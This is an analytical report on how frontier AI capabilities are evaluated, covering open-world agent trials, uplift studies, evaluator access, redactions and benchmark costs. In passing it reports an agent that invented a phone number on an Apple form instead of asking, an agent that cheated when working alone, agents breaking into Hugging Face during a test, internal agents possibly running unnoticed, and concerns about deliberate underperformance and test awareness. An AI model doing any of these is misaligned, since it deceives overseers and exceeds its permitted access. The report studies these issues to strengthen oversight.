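| C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel | Produced slower programs than a standard compiler with its optimisations off |
| Copy of the web framework Next.js | About 1 week | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's interface | Relied on existing tests and tools |
| Training a neural network to act as a computer | Hours to days | $20–200 a month | Succeeded with human guidance | Cheated when working alone |
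| Improving the training of a small language model | Days | Under $100 | Ran about 100 experiments overnight | Made only small improvements |

Agents kept long coding projects on course if the setup was good, but did much worse when they had to operate software through a screen. Cost was not clearly related to difficulty. Most of the accounts come only from the people who ran the projects. These examples can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed, because people are probably more likely to write up a project that worked.

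Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert work done in days, while critics thought it fell well below what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Both views were reasonable, because enthusiasts were comparing it with what agents could do before and critics with professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state which ability they are testing and what a success would prove.

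### The first CRUX trial

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test whether agents can write code, but few test whether they can handle the bureaucracy that follows. Here, that included security certificates, a public privacy policy, Apple's questionnaires and a review that often takes several days.

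The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can control a web browser. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. They defined success as publication, and recorded each time they had to step in and whether the agent was to blame.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being tested. Hiding the test might not have worked, since METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their capability. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a published app demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. Their argument holds only for successes, because the agent could fail deliberately.

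Two dry runs exposed faults in the setup. Both stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of staff time and $50.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30, which made the wait much more expensive. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, delegated the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

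The researchers stepped in five times. Four times, they did so because the scaffold had crashed or a step required a person, such as approving a two-factor login. Only the fifth was due to a mistake by the agent, which could not find the login details it had received earlier. After a team member prompted it to look again, it found a stored access key and continued.

The researchers found another error only later, in the logs. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent had invented one instead of asking them. They suspect their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot was badly formatted, so publication is weak evidence of quality.

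Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the agent had come close to fully automating the process, and that app stores should prepare for large numbers of submissions from agents. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

One success is compatible with almost any success rate, including one as low as 5%. But even a low rate would justify the warning. At $25 per submission, an agent that succeeded one time in ten would cost a spammer about $250 per published app, plus the cost of checking for replies. The trial also did not show how an agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections.

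Nearly all the earlier projects left out at least one of four things readers need: a clear statement of the ability tested, a record of human help, public logs, and costs alongside results. CRUX aims to provide all four, and it published the full logs of its first trial. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend dry runs and a second agent that monitors the first in real time. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.

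The researchers planned further trials on AI research, AI governance, complex software engineering and physical tasks. Repeating the app trial with each new model would be less informative, because later agents could find the published account online. They also say open-world evaluations cannot reliably rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

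### Judgement without quick feedback

Publishing an app at least has a clear outcome, whereas the outcome of choosing a research direction may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about it.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. Models had to design evaluations, with the weak results described earlier, and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

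LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, shows how evaluators can measure this kind of judgement. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes it as a set of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score the same arguments, and evaluators compare the two sets of scores. The experts only have to do this once, and evaluators can then test any number of models cheaply.

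The drawback is that a model will lose marks for noticing a flaw the experts missed, because their scores are the answer key. LMCA can therefore show that a model judges arguments as experts do, but not that it judges them better.

Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Models have improved steadily on LMCA since 2023 and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if that trend continued. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November, which is still a low score but a large improvement for eight months.

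Naam finds slower progress on real work. In OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, the length of task its models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The two findings are compatible, because models could be improving quickly at judging arguments but slowly at handling employees' requests. An LMCA question is a self-contained argument, whereas an employee's request may depend on months of unwritten context.

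METR's own tasks suggest that judgement is improving but don't show how fast. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are not enough to estimate a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

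### How much AI speeds people up

Researchers can also measure how much faster people work with AI. In a controlled study, they collect real tasks and randomly decide whether the person doing each one may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally difficult, so a large difference in working time is probably due to AI.

In 2025, METR studied experienced open-source developers working on software they knew well. The study covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, a figure that also appears in Edge's *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and is weak evidence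 about current ones, but the study still shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

METR then began a larger study, which had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that the study had become less reliable, for two reasons.

First, developers were holding back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them and make no difference to the other five. If the developer holds back the first five to avoid having to do them without AI, the study will show no benefit. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

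Second, many developers had begun to run several agents at once. Suppose that a developer working alone finishes three tasks one after another, each in three hours. With three agents working in parallel, each task takes four hours, but all three are done at the same time. A study that times each task separately would report a slowdown of a third, even though the developer now finishes in four hours what used to take nine.

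METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

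This design solves the first problem, because nobody chooses the task or has to work without AI. It also avoids the second by measuring the quality of the result after a given amount of human time. But it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The speed-up may also reflect how progress slows over time on this particular task. If people with Opus 4.6 made nearly all their progress in the first four hours, even a slightly better model could match their final result in about half the time.

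METR has also tried to learn from records that people produce anyway. One of its researchers analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using a coding agent to set an upper limit on how much AI was raising their productivity. Such records take little effort to collect, but an agent may do things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so the time a person would have needed for the same work can greatly exceed the time saved. Counts of output raise a similar problem. When Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, another METR researcher used standard economic assumptions to argue that this implied a speed-up of more than two times, an estimate that depends heavily on those assumptions.

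Access to a company's internal evidence does not remove this uncertainty. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Asking staff and experts

Asking people is much quicker. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 below the next risk level in its safety policy because the 16 researchers it polled said the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague.

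Anthropic's researchers know the model and the job better than almost anyone outside. But they work for a company that benefits from releasing the model, and their answer affected which safeguards the model would need. Polling more of them would not remove a bias that most of the staff might share. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because if all 16 said no and they were a random sample, the share of Anthropic's researchers who would have said yes is probably below 17% (the upper 95% limit).

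People can also be wrong without any conflict of interest. The developers in METR's 2025 study had just finished the tasks and still misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower. Anthropic's researchers had a harder question to answer, because they had to imagine the model doing an entire job.

Outside experts have less at stake but may know little about an unreleased model. In a better poll, an independent organisation might survey staff at several companies anonymously and ask for predictions it can check later, such as whether a team will hand a particular duty to AI within six months. After a few rounds, readers would know whose answers to trust.

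### Which methods can be continuous

The table compares one example of each method with METR's benchmark of long tasks. The times for LMCA and the poll are rough estimates.

| Method | Sample | Main cost | Time for one round | Comparable between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | More than 100 tasks, about 1,000 runs | Building the tasks | One to two weeks | Yes, until it saturates |
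| Open-world evaluation (CRUX) | One task, one run | Staff time, plus about $1,000 | Ten days, plus analysis | Barely |
| Scoring arguments (LMCA) | More than 1,000 arguments | Expert scores, collected once | Hours | Yes, up to expert level |
| Controlled study (METR, 2025) | 16 people, 246 tasks | Participants' time | Months | Only with similar people and tasks |
| Staff poll (Anthropic) | 16 people | Very little | Days | Only with the same question and similar people |

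LMCA is the easiest to run continuously, because evaluators can test a new model on the day it comes out. But it is still a benchmark, with an answer key that includes human judgements, so it will saturate like any other.

Controlled studies like the 2025 one are too slow to keep up with new models, but METR's fixed-task design is more promising. Evaluators could compare each major model with its predecessor on the same task and multiply the speed-ups to get a longer record. They would need new participants for each comparison, because people who had done the task before would already know what works. Errors would also build up, so after four equally precise comparisons the combined figure would be about twice as uncertain as a single one. And since the speed-up depends on the task, the record would need to cover more than one task.

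Open-world evaluations could be continuous in a looser sense. Running a trial like the first one every month would cost about $12,000 a year in model fees, which is little for a research group. Expert time is the tighter limit, because people have to set up each trial, judge the work and read logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A different task each month could give early warning of new agent abilities, though the results could not be plotted as a trend.

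Some real work leaves a public record that grows without any evaluator. METR has examined the dates of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. It has also examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such records take almost no effort to keep up to date, but they mix the work of people and AI. For the speedrun, METR had to separate human contributions from agent ones before it could draw any conclusion about what AI had added.

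## Who may test the models, and what the public may see

Most of these methods require access to the model being tested. Once a company has released a model, anyone can pay to use it. Before release, the company decides who may test it, with what tools and for how long, and usually how much of their findings the testers may publish.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that outside evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels.

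| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | What evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts, outputs and written reasoning; versions with fewer safeguards | Instructions given to the model, outline of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also further training on the evaluators' own data, and the probability of each token | Also a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A better estimate of the most the model can do |
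| AL3, "white-box" | Also the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, with a check on the company's own claims |

Even AL1 gives evaluators more access than customers get. A model on sale may refuse a dangerous request, and a customer often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability to help or is only refusing. Evaluators at AL1 can try a version that the company has not trained to refuse and switch off the filters that block some prompts and answers.

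Deeper access gives evaluators firmer results. AL2, for example, adds access to token probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question. Evaluators who ask 100 times still have a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99¹⁰⁰). If they can see the probabilities, they can read off the 1% after asking once. Token probabilities help less with agents, which can complete a long task in countless ways, so evaluators still have to run them many times.

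Further training matters more for setting an upper limit on a model's abilities. A little training on similar tasks can bring out an ability that the model doesn't show when prompted. If it still fails after that training, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

AL3 lets evaluators look for signs inside the model that it is hiding an ability. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models.

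Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator could work out a model's size and design from its token probabilities, leak a way around its safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to another. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and having them sign confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly feasible, which is plausible because companies have already offered most parts of it separately.

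One kind of access can sometimes make up for another. For example, evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outputs alone, however much time evaluators have.

### What the EU's code requires

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term precisely. It mentions three possible standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and regard AL1 as the minimum for signatories, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

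The code is more specific about time and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. It also requires signatories to let outside evaluators study a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. Where relevant, evaluation teams should also receive training data, test sets and earlier results.

A signatory can still release a model without an outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their risk reports, not the full reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore give evaluators broad access but publish little.

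Outside evaluators have often had less than 20 days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and they found no company that had given anyone more than 20 days. If testing takes longer, the company may change the model in the meantime, and the findings might then describe a version that nobody uses.

### Days instead of weeks

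In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and the company limits how many requests the connection will accept.

Suppose an evaluation needs 1,000 two-hour runs, and the connection can handle only 20 at a time. The work takes 100 hours, or about four days. If four groups share the connection equally, each can do five runs at a time and needs 400 hours, or almost 17 days. A group that has only a week must drop more than half of its runs, by testing fewer tasks or making fewer attempts at each.

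Lawrence Chan, who had left METR by then, told Axios that these problems arise because companies don't have to let anyone test an unreleased model, so "you have to stay on their good side." Even if nobody threatens it, an organisation that expects to ask for access again has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers cannot tell whether it has done so.

Governments also depend on companies' goodwill for access to models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The refusal led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told an MP in a written answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That may be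 true of most models, but a company can opt out of any test under a voluntary arrangement.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026.

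*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. The access included measurements from separate stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers could use internal systems much as employees do. But METR could not freely use all of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

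METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
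|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Every figure in the table is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method. The figure is lower when other developers are included, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast progress on real work.

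METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it. If that is right and the rate doubled, the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but is much less sure of the 80% estimate.

The assessment had weaknesses as an independent check. Anthropic and METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed all of this and added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its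 future access to companies.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment, and used it to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the redactions mainly covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

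In return, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Without such a right, a company could remove the evidence against a conclusion and leave a report that looked complete. The right lets readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its summary is harder to rely on than if that evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

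It is hard to guess which way Anthropic's interests would bias the published version. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) mentions that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, but it also strengthens the case for regulation.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a rare case where a public version can be compared with a private one, as Brinsa (2026) does in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators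 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording agreed with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain it was.

METR's private access also affected its judgement of the risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

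An earlier review shows that outsiders can also find ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR already considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests. A simple pass or fail would have hidden the fact that METR rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

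Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, has since asked for the redacted evidence. He wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 requesting the full assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

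Byrne's distinction is sound, because a committee that reads the evidence in private does not have to pass it to Anthropic's competitors. But more readers increase the chance of a leak, and most members of a parliamentary committee would need expert help to interpret measurements of training. A few independent specialists who read the full version and publish their opinions might be more useful. If they disagreed with METR, the public would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute.

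That would still leave everyone else relying on experts. Six weeks before the assessment came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra argued against this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. When a field has no agreed standards, researchers develop them by criticising each other's evidence, which they can't do if they haven't seen it.

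### Models that stay inside the company

METR's assessment covered scores for unreleased models, which public leaderboards leave out. Mowshowitz argues that these models make the acceleration visible. Someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously estimated the rate of progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate. When METR added recent internal models, the estimate rose to about 1.9 times.

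The two estimates differ by less than their uncertainty, since the confidence interval for the higher one starts at 1.5, so they are weak evidence that public data hide an acceleration. But Mowshowitz is right that outsiders cannot check. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend of earlier reasoning models. That could mean OpenAI's progress had not accelerated, or that the company had stronger models it had not released.

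Public evaluations also miss how companies use their own models. A developer can run thousands of copies for weeks on its own research, while an outside evaluator may be limited to a few hundred runs. The developer may therefore get far more out of the same model.

Some harm can also happen before the public has a model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test inside OpenAI. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, adds that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in by itself, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that outside evaluators should test models during training, because release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

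Holding back a model for safety can make public evaluation fall further behind. The question the British minister answered on 3 December was about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. A pause protects the public from misuse of the model, but it also stops independent evaluators from learning what the model can do. If the company keeps using the model internally, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know will grow.

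A few outsiders do see such models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on their own without people knowing, though only on a small scale. Tests of public models could not have supported that conclusion, because it depended on what the companies allowed their agents to do. The exercise needed the consent of four competing companies, any of which could refuse next time.

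### Chatbot Arena

Evaluators that test only public models can also depend on the companies they rank. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, shows visitors answers to their question from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. In April 2025, researchers from the AI developer Cohere and several universities published a paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accusing the site of favouring a few large companies.

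They objected mainly to private testing, in which the site let developers enter unreleased variants of a model under false names, see how they scored and publish only the result they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many results raises a score even if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 identical variants will, on average, be rated about two standard errors, or about 13 points, above its true value by luck. That can be enough to overtake a close rival.

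The researchers also found that large companies received far more data from the site. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To show that the data were valuable, they trained a model on them. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate automated test based on questions from the site.

The operators replied that any developer could submit private variants, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They saw no point in publishing scores for models the public could not try. They also disputed several figures and argued that the boost from luck fades as people keep voting after a model's release. But they accepted that they should change how they choose which models to show.

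The operators are right that new votes reduce the effect of early luck. If a variant enters with 3,000 votes and collects 27,000 more, the early votes make up a tenth of the total and the 13-point bonus shrinks to about one point. But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. A company that tries 27 styles of answer will learn which one visitors like best, and that style may have little to do with ability. For example, Meta advertised the second-place rating of a Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation, but the version that people could download came 32nd.

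The complaint came from people at Cohere, who had an interest in it because Cohere competes with other developers, but the remedy they proposed would apply to every developer. If the site published the number of private variants behind each released model, readers could allow for the developer having picked the best one, even without the individual scores.

### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who owned the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions.

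Epoch AI apologised in January 2025. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement, and its staff said they should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. They also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

A held-out set like this can reveal blatant cheating but not a modest advantage. If a model scores 25% on the 50 hidden problems, the standard error is about 6 points. Assuming the other 250 problems are equally hard, the model would have to score about 13 points higher on them for the difference to be statistically significant.

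When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, lower than the figure OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, used more computing power, and used a different set of problems, so the lower score is not evidence that it had trained on the answers. But for four months, the public had only the company's own figure, from a test the company owned.

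Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. Disclosure matters even without misuse, because contributors and readers need to know who can see the answers before deciding how far to trust a score. A funder can also support a benchmark without seeing the solutions, as Epoch AI's later arrangement for the 50 problems shows.

### Openness and the risk of helping attackers

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some material secret. Published tasks can end up in training data, and in security or biology they can also cause harm directly. For example, Axios reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a test in which models exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Publishing the test's tasks would reveal those flaws. Charnock and colleagues warn that full records of test runs could also be dangerous, because they could describe a dangerous pathogen or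 a way around a model's safeguards.

Publishing results carries less risk. An attacker can learn from AISI's account of its Zero Energy test that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at breaking into networks, but not how to get the version without safeguards or how the model got in. Defenders can use the same information to judge how urgently they need to prepare.

The US government has disclosed much less. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", as Taylor explains. The administration has also declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models. Lawfare described that framework in October 2026 as nominally voluntary, with government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests a model took or what would have counted as failing.

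Taylor, who helped set up the federal government's AI testing centre in 2023 and now runs an AI company, supports the classified benchmark but wants a public tier of tests as well. Taylor answers the worry about adversaries by pointing out that the cryptographic algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and that people trust them partly because anyone can look for weaknesses.

Engineers design a cipher to stay secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. The same reasoning applies to a test's methods but not to its questions, because a developer that knows the questions can train for them. The questions in a hacking test should probably stay secret for as long as they are in use.

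The government could publish the abilities that the benchmark covers, how it runs the tests, who checks them, and which models have taken them. Whether to publish the passing mark is a harder question, because a company that knows the score at which stricter rules apply may be tempted to submit a model that performs just below it. That is a reason to check for deliberate underperformance, and perhaps to withhold the exact mark, but not to keep the rest of the framework secret.

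## What evaluation costs and who pays

Even an evaluator with full access to a model has to pay for tasks, people and computing. These costs have risen since 2022 as tests have moved from single questions to long tasks. The organisations that publish their findings have small budgets compared with the companies they test.

### Where the money goes

The main costs of an evaluation are writing the tasks, measuring how people do on them, running the models, checking the results and maintaining the test.

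Writing GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Harder tests can cost far more. When the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better capability evaluations in early 2025, it expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

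Human baselines require skilled people's time. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, for a total of up to 568 hours.

Checking can cost more than the work being checked. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades the results on 8,316 separate points. According to the EvalEval Coalition's April 2026 article on Hugging Face, the agent's model fees are about $8,000. Grading costs $1,320 with a small model, but about $16,600 with the stronger o1. Human review is even slower, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews by engineers.

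Maintenance is easy to leave out of a budget because it produces no new benchmark to announce. According to *Funders*, one donor gave Epoch AI $70,000 in March 2025 just to improve FrontierMath, which was then a few months old. In 2026, OpenAI paid for an audit of the benchmark's data.

### The price of running the models

HELM's first round in 2022 cost about $100,000 for 30 models, or about $3,300 per model. Commercial fees made up $38,000 of that total, and computing for open models made up the rest.

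The 21,730 rollouts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) cost about $40,000. That is $1.84 per rollout, or about $490 for each of the 81 pairings of a model with a benchmark. HELM would have cost about $80 per pairing of a model with a scenario if every model had been run on all 42 scenarios. Evaluating one agent once on PaperBench costs about $9,500.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
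|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial model, up to 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | One agent, all the tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | One agent, 50 tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | One agent, all the tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | One agent, 75 contests | About $5,500 |
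| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because prices differ between models and some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Higher spending often doesn't improve results. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, one agent got 40% of the tasks right at a cost of $1,577, while another got 42% right for $171.

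HAL's $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would cost about $320,000, and eight PaperBench runs about $76,000. Averaging eight runs reduces the random variation in the score only to about a third of that for a single run (1/√8 = 0.35). Hugging Face concludes that universities, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. That seems right for agent benchmarks, though a university can still afford many older ones.

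### Why longer tasks cost more

Lawrence Chan's estimate for METR's kind of test shows how human baselines come to dominate the budget. Suppose evaluators write 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and want two people to complete each one:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

Chan expects this to cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $312 an hour, which looks high even for a specialist, but evaluators also have to recruit and supervise people and pay for failed attempts. If half of the attempts failed, they would be paying for 6,400 hours at about $156 an hour. Two successful attempts per task are also few, because people's times vary so much, and collecting four would double the cost.

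The cost of a human baseline rises at least in proportion to the length of the task. It probably rises faster, because fewer people can complete a very long task and fewer still can leave their jobs to attempt one. A faulty instruction also wastes far more paid time if it is noticed in the thirtieth hour rather than the first.

By the autumn of 2026, the best models could manage tasks a working week long, which is already longer than Chan's 32-hour tasks. If that length kept growing tenfold a year, an equivalent set a year later would need tasks of 320 hours each. The baselines alone would then take 32,000 hours and cost more than $10 million, and each attempt would take one person eight weeks.

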